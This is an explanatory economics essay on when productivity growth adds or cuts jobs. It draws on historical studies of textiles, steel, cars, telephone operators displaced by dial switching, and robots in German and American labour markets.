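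Each industry began to grow rapidly with a new technique. American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, steelmakers the Bessemer process in 1856, and Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. Output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year in cotton textiles (1820 to 1995), 2.4 percent in steel (1860 to 1982) and 1.4 percent in motor vehicles (1910 to 2007). During the nineteenth century, productivity in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the labour needed to make it more than tripled.

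Between 1950 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from about 350,000 to 16,000 in textile mills and from about 550,000 to 100,000 in steelworks. Employment in the car industry seems to have peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles, so no single event in the wider economy can explain both peaks.

All three industries spent more decades gaining jobs than losing them. Extrapolating the previous ten years' trend would therefore have been right most of the time, but badly wrong around the peak. Faster automation does not explain the shift from job growth to job loss. In *Automation and Jobs When Technology Boosts Employment*, a column on the same research, Bessen notes that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling.

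### How higher productivity can add or cut jobs

Bessen attributes this to a change in how buyers responded to lower prices. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

Suppose that workers produce more per hour, wages stay the same, and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to buyers. The price then falls in proportion to the rise in productivity, so sales grow by the elasticity times productivity growth. Each unit also takes less labour, which has to come off:

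employment growth = (elasticity − 1) × productivity growth

If productivity grows by 3 percent a year, employment grows by 1.5 percent a year when the elasticity is 1.5 and shrinks by 1.5 percent a year when it is 0.5. For large changes the effects compound, so doubling productivity multiplies employment by 2 raised to the power (elasticity − 1).

| Elasticity | Price | Sales | Labour per unit | Employment |
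|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −50% | +183% | −50% | +41% |
| 1.0 | −50% | +100% | −50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | −50% | +41% | −50% | −29% |

If the price of a product covers only wages, employment depends on total spending on the product. Mills hire when cheaper cloth leads people to spend more on cloth, and cut jobs when it leads people to spend less. The speed of technical progress affects how fast employment changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

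The formula depends on prices following productivity, which they did fairly closely. The correlation between productivity and the ratio of wages to prices was 0.98 in textiles and 0.88 in steel, where it weakened after 1974 as energy and materials became more expensive.

The formula also holds only if making the product still requires labour. If a machine does the whole job, extra sales create no work for the people who used to do it. Machines have rarely taken over whole occupations. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation.

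### Why demand becomes less elastic

People buy a product first for the uses they value most. In the early nineteenth century, the average American adult had one set of clothing, and cloth was expensive. When the price fell, people bought a second and a third set. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets, and cheaper cloth went into curtains and upholstery. Further price cuts no longer raised sales much.

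In a hypothetical town, a roll of cloth has 100 possible uses, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. People buy a roll for every use worth more than the price. Weavers earn $1 an hour and the price just covers their wages, so a roll that costs $80 takes 80 hours to make.

| Price and hours per roll | Rolls sold | Total hours of work | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1.0 |
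| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 0.11 |

Employment rises until the price reaches $50 and falls after that, even though only the weavers' productivity has changed. Bessen proves that several common distributions of the values, including the bell curve, produce the same pattern, with demand elastic when the price is high enough and inelastic when it is low enough.

To estimate the elasticities, he assumed that the values of the different uses follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For each industry, he then found the curve that best fitted consumption per person at each level of labour productivity.

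| Industry | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The curves account for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption, but many smooth curves would fit well because productivity and consumption both rose for most of the period. Bessen also tested whether the elasticity could have been constant and rejected this for all three industries, which is better evidence than the close fit. Rising incomes probably played a smaller part than falling prices. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold.

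The curves are much less useful for forecasting. Bessen fitted them to the whole history, including the years when demand levelled off, and a forecaster in 1880 would have struggled to guess how much cloth people would eventually want. The warning level also differs by industry. His estimates imply that the elasticity falls to one when consumption per person reaches about a quarter of its ceiling for cloth, half for steel and 70 percent for motor vehicles.

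If demand for factory goods is generally closer to its limit than demand for services, knowing whether an industry is in manufacturing could help predict whether it will shed workers. Bessen tested this with data on computer use in 227 industries between 1984 and 2007. In manufacturing, the average level of computer use was associated with a fall in working hours of about 3 percent a year. In other industries it was associated with a rise of about 1 percent a year, which could be due to chance. The difference between the sectors remained when he compared each industry only with itself over time, but computer use was then associated with slower growth in both. So the distinction may help rank industries without showing which ones will grow.

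### Population, trade and rival products

Population growth and working hours, as well as elasticity, affect when an industry's employment starts to fall. Bessen's estimates are for consumption per person, so they leave out the demand added by a growing American population. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year and population by 1.5 percent, employment holds steady at an elasticity of 0.5 rather than 1, the figure for a constant population. An industry can therefore keep adding workers for years after demand has become inelastic. Shorter working hours have a similar effect, since the same amount of work then takes more people.

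Trade matters too. Bessen compared actual job losses with those his curves predict from productivity and demand alone. Between 1950 and 2011, the predicted losses were 71 percent of the actual losses in textiles and 80 percent in steel. For textiles after 1995, the figure was only 35 percent, mainly because American clothing makers, who bought the mills' cloth, lost business to foreign competitors. Imported cloth played a smaller part, as net imports were still only about 9 percent of domestic production in 2005.

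These percentages probably overstate the role of technology. The curves use productivity as their only explanation for changes in demand, so they also pick up any change in tastes or incomes that happened at the same time.

A rival product can end an industry's growth more abruptly than satiation can. American manufacturers made 538,000 carriages, buggies and sulkies in 1914 but only 34,000 in 1921, as cars and trucks replaced them. The carriage makers' own productivity contributed little to this decline. Steel may have lost demand in the same way, though less severely, since the 1970s, when aluminium began to replace it in cars and cans.

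### Losses in one industry and gains in others

Three industries are a small sample, and Bessen chose them partly because they have long records. *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) covers 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. It measures technical progress by total factor productivity, the output growth that increases in labour and capital cannot explain.

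This productivity measure is calculated partly from employment, so an error in the employment figures would create a false link between productivity and jobs. Autor and Salomons therefore replaced each industry's productivity growth with the average for the same industry in the other countries. They then estimated how employment responded in the same year and over the next five years.

An industry whose productivity grew faster by one standard deviation, or about 2.6 percent, had about 2 percent less employment as a result. Comparing industries only within the same broad sector, such as manufacturing, gives a loss of about 1 percent. Demand thus made up for only some of the labour saved, as one would expect if most industries in rich countries are past the point where productivity growth starts to reduce employment.

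Other industries gained. When suppliers become more productive, their customers get cheaper inputs and can expand. Higher productivity also raises incomes, which people spend on many kinds of goods and services. Lakkineni's *Innovations and Work* repeated the analysis for 12 countries from 1995 to 2020, allowing seven years instead of five for the effects to appear.

| Source of the change | Effect on an industry's employment, Autor and Salomons | Effect on an industry's employment, Lakkineni |
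|---|---|---|
| Its own productivity | −0.95% | −0.72% |
| Its suppliers' productivity | +0.97% | +0.29% (not significant) |
| Its customers' productivity | +0.10% (not significant) | −0.02% (not significant) |
| 1% growth in the rest of the economy | +0.63% | +0.26% |

The first three rows give the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in productivity growth. Overall, Autor and Salomons estimated that productivity growth reduced employment by about 8 percent over 37 years in the industries where it occurred, but raised total employment by nearly a fifth. Lakkineni found a much smaller net gain.

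The loss within the industry is the more reliable result, because it appears in both studies. The gains elsewhere are harder to establish. Lakkineni found that the effect of national growth on employment disappeared after controlling for everything that happened in a given country in a given year. But that includes national growth itself, so the controls remove nearly all the variation that could have revealed an effect.

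Leaving the controls out is also risky. In a comment published with the original paper, Richard Rogerson pointed out that trade and other forces could move productivity and employment together, and might affect each country differently. He concluded that the method finds correlations and cannot reliably measure how much technology adds to total employment.

In a second comment, John Haltiwanger questioned the productivity measure. By this measure, 45 percent of American industries became less productive over the whole period, which is hard to believe if it reflects only technology. In his own simpler estimate for the United States, employment still fell by about 0.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in productivity.

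The wider literature tends to agree with Autor and Salomons on total employment. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, reviewed 127 studies of industrialised countries and found more support for technology's job-creating effects than for its replacement of workers. But they counted studies rather than averaging effect sizes, so many small gains could count for more than a few large losses. Studies that measured technology by productivity, as Autor and Salomons did, more often found negative than positive effects on net employment.

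These spillovers complicate the use of the employment trend as a predictor. An industry may have grown because its suppliers improved or its customers became richer, and either can stop. In Autor and Salomons' data, an industry's own productivity accounted for about a third of the variation in how much each industry contributed to total job growth. Adding suppliers, customers and national income raised that share to about three fifths.

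### What industry totals leave out

Not everyone who made cloth gained from the early growth of the cotton mills. Bessen estimates that home production of cotton cloth in 1820 equaled the work of about 5,600 full-time workers. By 1830, little of that production was left. Some home weavers may have moved to the mills, but the industry's employment figures don't show how many did or what they earned there.

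An industry's total employment can also hide changes in the kind of work it offers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) separates existing kinds of work from kinds that emerged later in 84 American industries between 1978 and 1998. Industries more exposed to automation lost existing work early on. They also seem to have gained new kinds of work, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. Even if the gains were real, workers who lost their jobs early would have had to wait for the new work and might not have had the right skills.

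In the studies that Hötte and colleagues reviewed, low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers did badly even though the overall effect on employment did not look negative.

### When a trend carries forward

An industry's employment trend should continue after a technology shock if demand stays on the same side of the turning point. A falling trend is more reliable than a rising one because, in Bessen's model, elasticity declines as a product gets cheaper. So an industry that is losing jobs because its market is saturated will normally keep losing them, while one growing because of unmet demand will eventually meet that demand. A declining industry can still recover if someone finds a major new use for its product, or if the decline came from imports that later fall.

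The size of the shock matters as well. In the town with 100 uses for cloth, a new loom that cuts the price from $80 to $70 raises the hours of work from 1,600 to 2,100. A loom that cuts it from $80 to $10 reduces them to 900, because the price falls well past the point where hours peak. The industry had the same past trend in both cases. Past growth is therefore least reliable as a sign of future growth when a technology is very powerful, even if demand was highly elastic when it arrived.

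Elasticity may also have fallen across many industries. Autor and Salomons compared industries within the same broad sector and found that higher productivity had almost no effect on an industry's employment in the 1970s but clearly reduced it in later decades. They had to use a shorter time lag for the 1970s, so the two periods are not fully comparable. Still, an employment trend from a period when productivity gains eliminated few of an industry's jobs could be misleading in a period when they eliminate many.

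Data on how sales responded to the most recent price cuts would help predict job losses. If a 10 percent cut used to raise sales by 20 percent and now raises them by 8 percent, the industry may be close to shedding workers, even if population growth keeps its ten-year employment trend positive.

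## Telephone operators replaced by dialling, 1920 to 1940

Between 1920 and 1940, dial telephones replaced most local operators in one American city after another. We can study what happened both to the people who held these jobs and to those who might have taken them later, which isn't possible with the long records of cotton, steel and cars because they contain only job counts. Operators also had very high turnover, so this is a good case for studying whether churn (hiring and leaving beyond what a change in headcount requires) softens a technology shock.

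Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied women who were operators when their city switched to dialling and young women who reached working age afterwards. The operators did worse than similar operators elsewhere. The younger women seem to have found other work, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks.

### The job and the machine

Operators connected calls by plugging wires into sockets on a switchboard. The work grew faster than the network, because operators had to be able to connect each new subscriber to all the others. Ten subscribers form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

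In 1920, about 135,000 people worked as operators in the telephone industry. More than two thirds of them were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. Former operators remembered the job as better paid and more interesting than factory work, but most women did not stay long. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, recorded operator turnover of up to 40 percent a year. An exchange with 100 operators that lost 40 in a year and hired 40 replacements would have a churn rate of 0.80. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point, although only about 4 percent of the young women in this group who were working in 1920 were operators.

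Dial telephones let callers make local connections themselves. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange. AT&T's engineers began recommending the system for large cities in 1917 and expected it to cut the number of operators there by up to 80 percent. The company still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and it preferred experienced women for this work.

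Preparing an exchange for dialling took two or three years, but the change itself, known as a cutover, took minutes. Similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched, and the rest served as a comparison.

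### A growing job that machines took over

The employment trend did not predict that operators would lose work. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 73,000 in 1910 to 135,000 in 1920, a trend of +0.59 on the scale used for the Swedish industries. This growth was part of the reason AT&T automated, because it did so where the network had become too complex to run by hand. In separate work on the company, Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. Cities that were about to switch had been adding young operators faster than other cities.

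The number of young operators fell immediately after a city's cutover to dialling. Feigenbaum and Gross put the drop at 50 to 80 percent, which is probably too high. They adjusted each city's operator count for its population in the same census year. But a growing city gains people and operators together, so this adjustment hides much of the growth in operators before the cutover.

*When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (Arora 2026) replaced the original controls with each city's 1910 population and number of employed young women. The average drop in the number of young operators after a cutover shrank from 0.62 to 0.45 log points, or from about 46 to 36 percent. The result also became less robust. It would survive a difference in underlying trends only 0.7 times as large as the worst one before the cutovers, compared with about twice as large under the original controls. The cutovers still reduced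 the number of young operators, but by less than Feigenbaum and Gross reported.

Operator employment held up much better nationally. The telephone industry had 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, and ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an entry in an online history of engineering, puts AT&T's peak at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. The cutovers to dialling usually came with higher telephone charges, so they do not explain the later growth by making calls cheaper, in the way that cheaper cloth explains the growth of the mills.

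Who held the jobs also changed, which the census totals don't show. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Most of the change was in age, as one would expect if the company hired far fewer young women and kept many of its experienced operators, although the Depression may also have discouraged operators from leaving.

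### The operators ten years on

Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross got around this by using FamilySearch, a genealogy site whose users attach census records to their relatives' pages. They linked about 27,000 women who were operators in 1920 or 1930 to their records in the next census, and weighted the sample to resemble operators in general.

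For about three quarters of the operators, they also found working women of a similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, almost five per operator on average. They then compared the gap between operators and neighbours in cities that switched to dialling during the decade with the gap in cities that did not. This removes much of the effect of a city's general economic troubles, which should have hurt both operators and their neighbours.

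| Age at the first census | Gap in being an operator ten years later, no cutover | Same gap, cutover | Effect of cutover on working | Effect on typical pay of occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 17 points | 12 points | −4.1 points | −6% |
| 21–25 | 25 points | 17 points | −2.6 points (not significant) | −7% |
| 26 and over | 40 points | 26 points | −6.6 points | −4% |
| All | 25 points | 16 points | −4.2 points | −6% |

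The cutover removed roughly a third of the women who would otherwise still have been operators, and the proportion was similar at every age. Older women were more likely to lose operator work because more of them would have stayed. Women who were no longer working at all account for about half of the operator jobs lost among those over 25. The estimates for younger women's employment are less certain, and the one for ages 16 to 20 is no longer significant when Feigenbaum and Gross compare each operator only with her matched neighbours.

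The last column covers only women who were still working. It uses the typical pay of women in each occupation in 1940, so it misses anyone who kept the same kind of job at lower pay. Cutovers also made these women about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying group of occupations.

Few operators found another job in the industry. A cutover to dialling raised the chance of having a different telephone job by only 1 percentage point, and had no clear effect on the chance of operating a switchboard for another kind of employer. The new equipment created maintenance jobs for technicians, but almost all the technicians were men. An industry's growth does little to help displaced workers if they cannot get the new jobs.

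A census taken every ten years also misses shorter spells of hardship. A woman who lost her job in 1924, spent a year out of work and then married might look the same in the 1930 census as one who had left her job by choice.

### How far attrition could go

If all operators were equally likely to leave, turnover this high could absorb almost all of an 80 percent cut. Suppose an exchange has 100 operators, will need 20 after the cutover and has three years to prepare. If each operator has a 40 percent chance of leaving each year, about 22 of the original 100 will remain at the end, and the company will have to dismiss two.

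But operators cannot all have been equally likely to leave. If each had a 40 percent chance of leaving every year, fewer than one in 100 would still be in the job after ten years, yet roughly a quarter of the operators in cities without a cutover were still operators at the next census. A few may have left and returned, but it seems more likely that many women left quickly while a smaller group made a career of it.

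Suppose instead that 25 of the 100 operators intend to stay and the other 75 account for all 40 departures in a normal year. After three years of attrition, about 33 of the original women remain, so the company has to dismiss 13. Most of the women at risk are those who intended to stay. Average turnover is the same in both examples, but it protects the workforce much less when the same jobs keep changing hands.

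A manual exchange also needs enough operators to handle its calls until the day of the cutover, so the company cannot leave posts empty for three years. It can fill them with temporary workers, but then those workers lose their jobs instead.

Evidence on how AT&T handled this is limited. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 report by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, which surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboard rooms. The other 27 had no reported job. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help them find work, which suggests that attrition had not solved the problem.

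The census does not record why a woman left her job, so the results for incumbents do not distinguish dismissals from voluntary departures. They measure the average effect of a cutover on all operators, including many who would have left anyway. The effect on the women who lost their jobs because of it was probably much larger.

### The young women who came later

High turnover made the loss of operator jobs matter more to young women looking for a first job. An exchange with 100 operators that replaces 40 a year offers about 400 openings in a decade. If it shrinks to 20 operators with the same rate of turnover, it offers only 80. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the cutovers removed nearly 2 percent of young women's jobs, but may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of women in the generations in which operating was most common.

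Even so, they found no fall in the share of young women working and no significant change in the share at school or married, although the mix of jobs changed.

| Change after a cutover | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working women who were telephone operators | −1.88 points | −1.16 points |
| Share who were typists, stenographers or secretaries | +0.49 points (not significant) | +0.55 points |
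| Share who worked in restaurants | +1.20 points | +0.44 points |
| Typical pay of occupation | −1.9% | −0.2% (not significant) |

Women in their early twenties moved into restaurant work and into office work, which paid about as well as operating. Teenagers went mainly into restaurants, which paid less. The 1.9 percent fall in typical pay is an average over all working women aged 16 to 20, most of whom would never have become operators. The loss must have been considerably larger for those who would have.

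The estimate for newcomers is too imprecise to show whether they escaped the harm that incumbents suffered. Cutovers reduced the share of all young women working as operators by 0.66 percentage points. Among incumbents, about half of the lost operator jobs became lost employment. If the same had happened to newcomers, the share of young women working would have fallen by about 0.33 points. The estimated change in that share has a standard error of 0.43 points, so the study could easily have missed a fall of this size.

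Feigenbaum and Gross's measure of work adds to the doubt. It counts a woman as working if she was in the labour force and reported an occupation, so it may include some women who were looking for jobs. Their estimates for later cohorts also adjust for population in each census year, the type of control that Arora criticised, and Arora did not retest those estimates. In their favour, they found no difference in young women's employment trends before the cutovers, and their results barely changed when they allowed for the growth predicted by each city's mix of industries.

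The changes in the mix of jobs cannot settle the matter either. Shares of working women add up to 100 percent, so when the operators' share falls, other shares have to rise, even if fewer women are working. Which shares rose is more informative. If the lost operator jobs had been spread over other occupations in proportion to their size, secretarial work would have gained about 0.18 percentage points and restaurant work 0.06. Among all women aged 16 to 25, secretarial work gained 0.52 points and restaurant work 0.81.

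### Turnover or growth elsewhere

Once AT&T stopped filling most operator vacancies, turnover among operators could not help newcomers, who needed openings in other jobs. Turnover in offices and restaurants could provide some openings, but it did not add to the number of jobs. If that number had stayed the same, the extra young women would have had to displace other workers or go without work. For employment to hold up after a city lost its operator jobs, other employers had to create new ones.

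Other employers do seem to have added jobs for young women. In an earlier version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) searched local newspapers and found that help-wanted advertisements for typists and waitresses became about 20 percent more common after cutovers to dialling, but advertisements for secretaries and stenographers did not. An advertisement may only be for a replacement, so the rise could reflect turnover rather than growth. But if more young women had been competing for the same number of jobs, employers would have found staff more easily and probably advertised less.

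Most of the extra secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed such workers before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that lawyers and doctors may previously have lost potential stenographers to the telephone company. They found no sign that young white women pushed other groups out of these occupations. They also found no clear fall in wages, although their data could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

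Office work was growing across the country anyway. White-collar jobs employed about a fifth of working women outside farming in 1900 and nearly half by 1950. Because the study compares cities in the same years, this national growth cannot by itself explain why secretarial work grew more in cities that had switched to dialling. The growth may still have made the adjustment much easier everywhere, but the study cannot test this because there was no comparable group of cities without it.

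The Depression is the nearest thing to a test. The average results did not depend on the decade in which a city switched to dialling. But where the slump of the early 1930s was most severe, young women's employment fell after cutovers, and the effect grew steadily with the severity of the slump. This suggests that demand elsewhere was important, but it does not separate the effect of demand from that of turnover, because workers also quit less in a slump, as Davis and colleagues found in more recent American data. The worst-hit cities probably had both less growth and less turnover.

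The effects on young women's employment were also worse in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, which mainly employed men. The likely problem was a lack of suitable openings, and there is less reason to think that operators' turnover differed in these cities. This suggests that growth in the receiving sectors, rather than turnover, was the main protection for newcomers, but the evidence is not strong because manufacturing cities differed from other places in many ways.

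The study cannot measure the effect of turnover because it covers only one occupation and has no low-turnover job affected by the same machine for comparison. Age is an imperfect substitute for turnover. Younger operators were more likely to leave anyway and lost fewer long-term jobs, but they also had less experience to lose. The office jobs that took in newcomers had high turnover too, so newcomers may have benefited from both growth and frequent vacancies.

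A single dominant employer probably made recovery harder for incumbent operators. In Sweden, the workers who recovered best often returned to their old industry. An operator whose city had switched to dialling would usually have had to move to another city to do the same, and older operators did become more likely to move away. But a company with exchanges all over the country could plan years ahead and offer some operators a transfer, which a small firm under pressure from competitors might not be able to do.

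The newcomers had advantages that others may lack. They were white and American-born at a time when many employers discriminated, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Dialling also did not automate typing or waiting tables. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) finds that workers adjust less easily when a technology affects a cluster of similar occupations, because the jobs they would normally move to are affected too.

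## Industrial robots in Germany

Industrial robots in Germany seem to have harmed new workers more than existing ones, whereas dial telephones more clearly harmed the women already working as operators than those who came later. Factory employment fell in the regions most exposed to robots, mainly because factories hired fewer young people. Many existing workers stayed with their employers and moved to different work in the same plant.

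In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) followed both groups through German social security records from 1994 to 2014. They defined robots as reprogrammable machines that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without a human operator. Almost all of the robots went to factories, but some kinds of factory installed far more than others, so this is a good case for testing what the label "manufacturing" predicts.

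### Measuring exposure to robots

The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry, but not by region. Dauth and colleagues therefore predicted each region's robots from its mix of industries in 1994:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs × robots added nationally per 1,000 workers in that industry)

German carmakers added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers. A region with a tenth of its jobs in car making and no other robot-using industry would thus have an exposure of more than 10 robots per 1,000 workers. The average across 402 regions was 4.6, which was higher than the exposure of three quarters of the regions because a few car-making areas had extreme values. The most exposed were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants.

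The formula assumes that an industry added robots at the same rate everywhere. This keeps a region's own troubles out of the measure, but a boom or slump in a whole German industry could affect both its robot purchases and its hiring. Dauth and colleagues therefore used robot adoption in the same industries in seven other European countries as an instrument, keeping only the part of German exposure that adoption abroad could predict. If French, Italian and Swedish carmakers all bought robots in the same years, the likely cause is better robots. The method would fail if something else, such as a change in world demand for cars, hit the same industries in all these countries.

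They also adjusted for each region's share of jobs in nine broad industry groups, its trade with China and Eastern Europe, and its investment in computers. So they were largely comparing regions with similar amounts of manufacturing but different kinds.

### Factory jobs lost and service jobs gained

| Sector | Change in employment for each extra robot per 1,000 workers | Standard error | Jobs per robot |
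|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.47% | 0.29 | −1.7 |
| Other industries | +0.72% | 0.46 | +2.0 |
| Total | +0.07% | 0.18 | +0.3 |

The last column comes from a separate estimate of jobs relative to population. The average region had 28 jobs in the social security records for every 100 residents, so one robot per 1,000 workers means 0.28 robots per 1,000 residents. Manufacturing employment fell by about 0.48 jobs per 1,000 residents, or 1.7 jobs per robot (0.48 / 0.28). Without the instrument, Dauth and colleagues got similar figures of −1.4 and +1.8 jobs.

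The standard errors are large because regions with the same industries share the same shocks, so the 402 regions provide much less information than 402 independent observations would. The factory losses and the service gains are both statistically significant with conventional standard errors, but neither is significant with the more cautious ones in the table.

Nearly 90 percent of the growth outside manufacturing was in business services, such as computing, cleaning and security. Employment in hotels, restaurants and hairdressers hardly changed. Factories that became more productive may have bought more services from local firms, but some may have outsourced work they used to do themselves. If a car plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, the statistics show a lost manufacturing job and a new service job, even if the same person does the work. Dauth and colleagues raise this possibility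 but do not measure it. Any such outsourcing would make both the manufacturing loss and the service gain look larger than they were.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Dauth and colleagues sorted the people working in each sector in 2014 by what they had been doing in 1994, to find out who was missing from the factories. The table shows how much each of these groups contributed to the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers on the sector's employment growth, in percentage points.

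| Situation in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| At another plant in the sector | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| In the other sector, same region | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| In another region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Not employed | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

People who had not yet started work in 1994 account for just over half of the job loss in manufacturing. Adding those who would otherwise have come from other industries, other regions or unemployment brings the share to 83 percent. Incumbents account for the rest. More of them stayed at their original plant, but fewer found work at another plant.

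In regions more exposed to robots, employment shifted from manufacturing to services because new workers who would have started out in factories started out in services instead. Robots did not push existing factory workers into services. The number who had moved from manufacturing to another sector in the same region was, if anything, slightly lower where exposure was high.

It is less certain whether the new openings fully made up for the lost ones. The gain of 0.57 for young people in services has a standard error of 0.35. Almost 30 percent of the total gain in services also came from people who had worked in other regions in 1994, so some of it may be matched by losses in those regions.

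Young people also shifted from apprenticeships towards university. For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship qualification fell by 0.09 percentage points. Their jobs involved less routine work. Some may therefore have ended up better off than they would have been in a factory, but Dauth and colleagues did not follow their earnings over time.

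### Staying at the same plant

The analysis of incumbents followed about 720,000 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994, were aged 22 to 44 and had been in their jobs for at least two years. The table compares a worker in an industry that added 26 robots per 1,000 workers (the 75th percentile of exposure) with a similar worker in an industry that added 5.5 (the 25th percentile).

| Where the person worked over the next 20 years | Difference in days worked | Difference in earnings, as a share of one year's initial pay |
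|---|---|---|
| Original employer | +171 | +43% |
| Other manufacturers | −91 | −37% |
| Services | −50 | −15% |
| All employers | +30 | −9% |

Only the differences at the original employer are statistically significant. The overall earnings loss, equivalent to about €3,400 over 20 years, could easily be due to chance.

Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who stayed gained and those who had to leave lost. The table does not establish this, because it adds up earnings by where people earned them, and anyone who spends longer with one employer will earn more there and less elsewhere. The extra 171 days are 47 percent of a year, and the extra earnings are 43 percent of a year's pay, so the additional time can account for the whole gain. *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, concluded that the greater job stability came with lower wages.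 Robots seem to have made incumbents' jobs more secure, but there is little sign that they raised incumbents' wages.

Many of those who stayed changed occupations, and nearly 60 percent of the extra days at the original employer were in a new one. The regional data show the same pattern, and the new occupations typically paid more, employed more graduates and involved less routine work. These are averages for everyone in an occupation, so a machinist who becomes a technician at 45 may not earn a typical technician's wage.

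Machine operators in highly exposed industries lost the equivalent of 41 percent of a year's pay over 20 years, or about 2 percent a year, compared with those in less exposed industries. Processing and maintenance workers lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and scientists seem to have gained slightly, but those estimates are not statistically significant.

These losses are much smaller than the 24 percent that displaced Swedish workers lost in their first year, but they are averages over all machine operators, most of whom may never have lost a job. The sample also excludes anyone who was over 44 in 1994, and in Sweden older workers lost the most when their workplaces closed.

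### Why employment fell in American regions

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, applied much the same method to 722 American commuting zones (local labour markets) and got a very different result. They used robot adoption in five European countries to predict exposure to robots between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent relative to other zones, or about six jobs lost per robot.

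Other areas benefit when robots make goods cheaper, so the local estimate overstates the national loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for this with a model of trade between areas and estimated a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on assumptions such as a 30 percent cost saving from using robots.

The gap between the countries is unlikely to be due to chance. The German estimate of +0.3 jobs per robot has a standard error of 1.1 or 2.2, depending on the method. The German data are compatible with a small net loss, but not with a loss of six jobs per robot.

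Much of the difference arose outside the factories. In the United States, employment also fell in retail, construction and personal services, probably because people who had lost jobs or pay spent less locally. In Germany, robots did not cause mass layoffs. Factory workers who keep their jobs also keep spending, which may be one reason German services held up.

Unions and works councils could explain the retention. Works councils, which represent employees within a firm, can negotiate concessions on pay or hours to prevent layoffs. Dauth and colleagues split the regions by their 1993 union membership. In the more unionised half, each extra robot per 1,000 workers reduced manufacturing employment by 0.26 percent, compared with 0.75 percent in the other half, and the increase in workers staying at their plant was twice as large. But these differences are no larger than their standard errors,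 and the two groups of regions may differ in other ways.

Entrants account for 0.13 points of the fall in factory jobs in the more unionised regions and 0.42 points in the others. This split also fits badly with the idea that protecting incumbents shifts the burden onto the young, because young people would then have lost more factory jobs where unions were strong. Strong unions may have coincided with factories doing well enough to protect both groups.

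Export demand is another possible explanation. Dauth and colleagues separated robots in car making from all others and found that both kinds reduced manufacturing employment by a similar amount. But the gain in service employment came almost entirely from car robots, at 0.71 percent compared with 0.07 percent for the rest. German carmakers sell to much of the world, so lower costs could raise their sales even when demand at home was close to its limit. The firms that supply them with services would then have grown too. In the American data, robots in car making reduced employment about as much as other robots did.

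This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The estimates for the two kinds of robot are imprecise, and the adjustment for trade covers only China and Eastern Europe, not Germany's other export markets.

Training has less direct support. The three quarters of German workers who had completed an apprenticeship lost about as much in earnings as workers without any qualification, even though their training might have made it easier to move them to new tasks. Dauth and colleagues also found no evidence that incumbents went back to university, and they have no data on training inside the plants.

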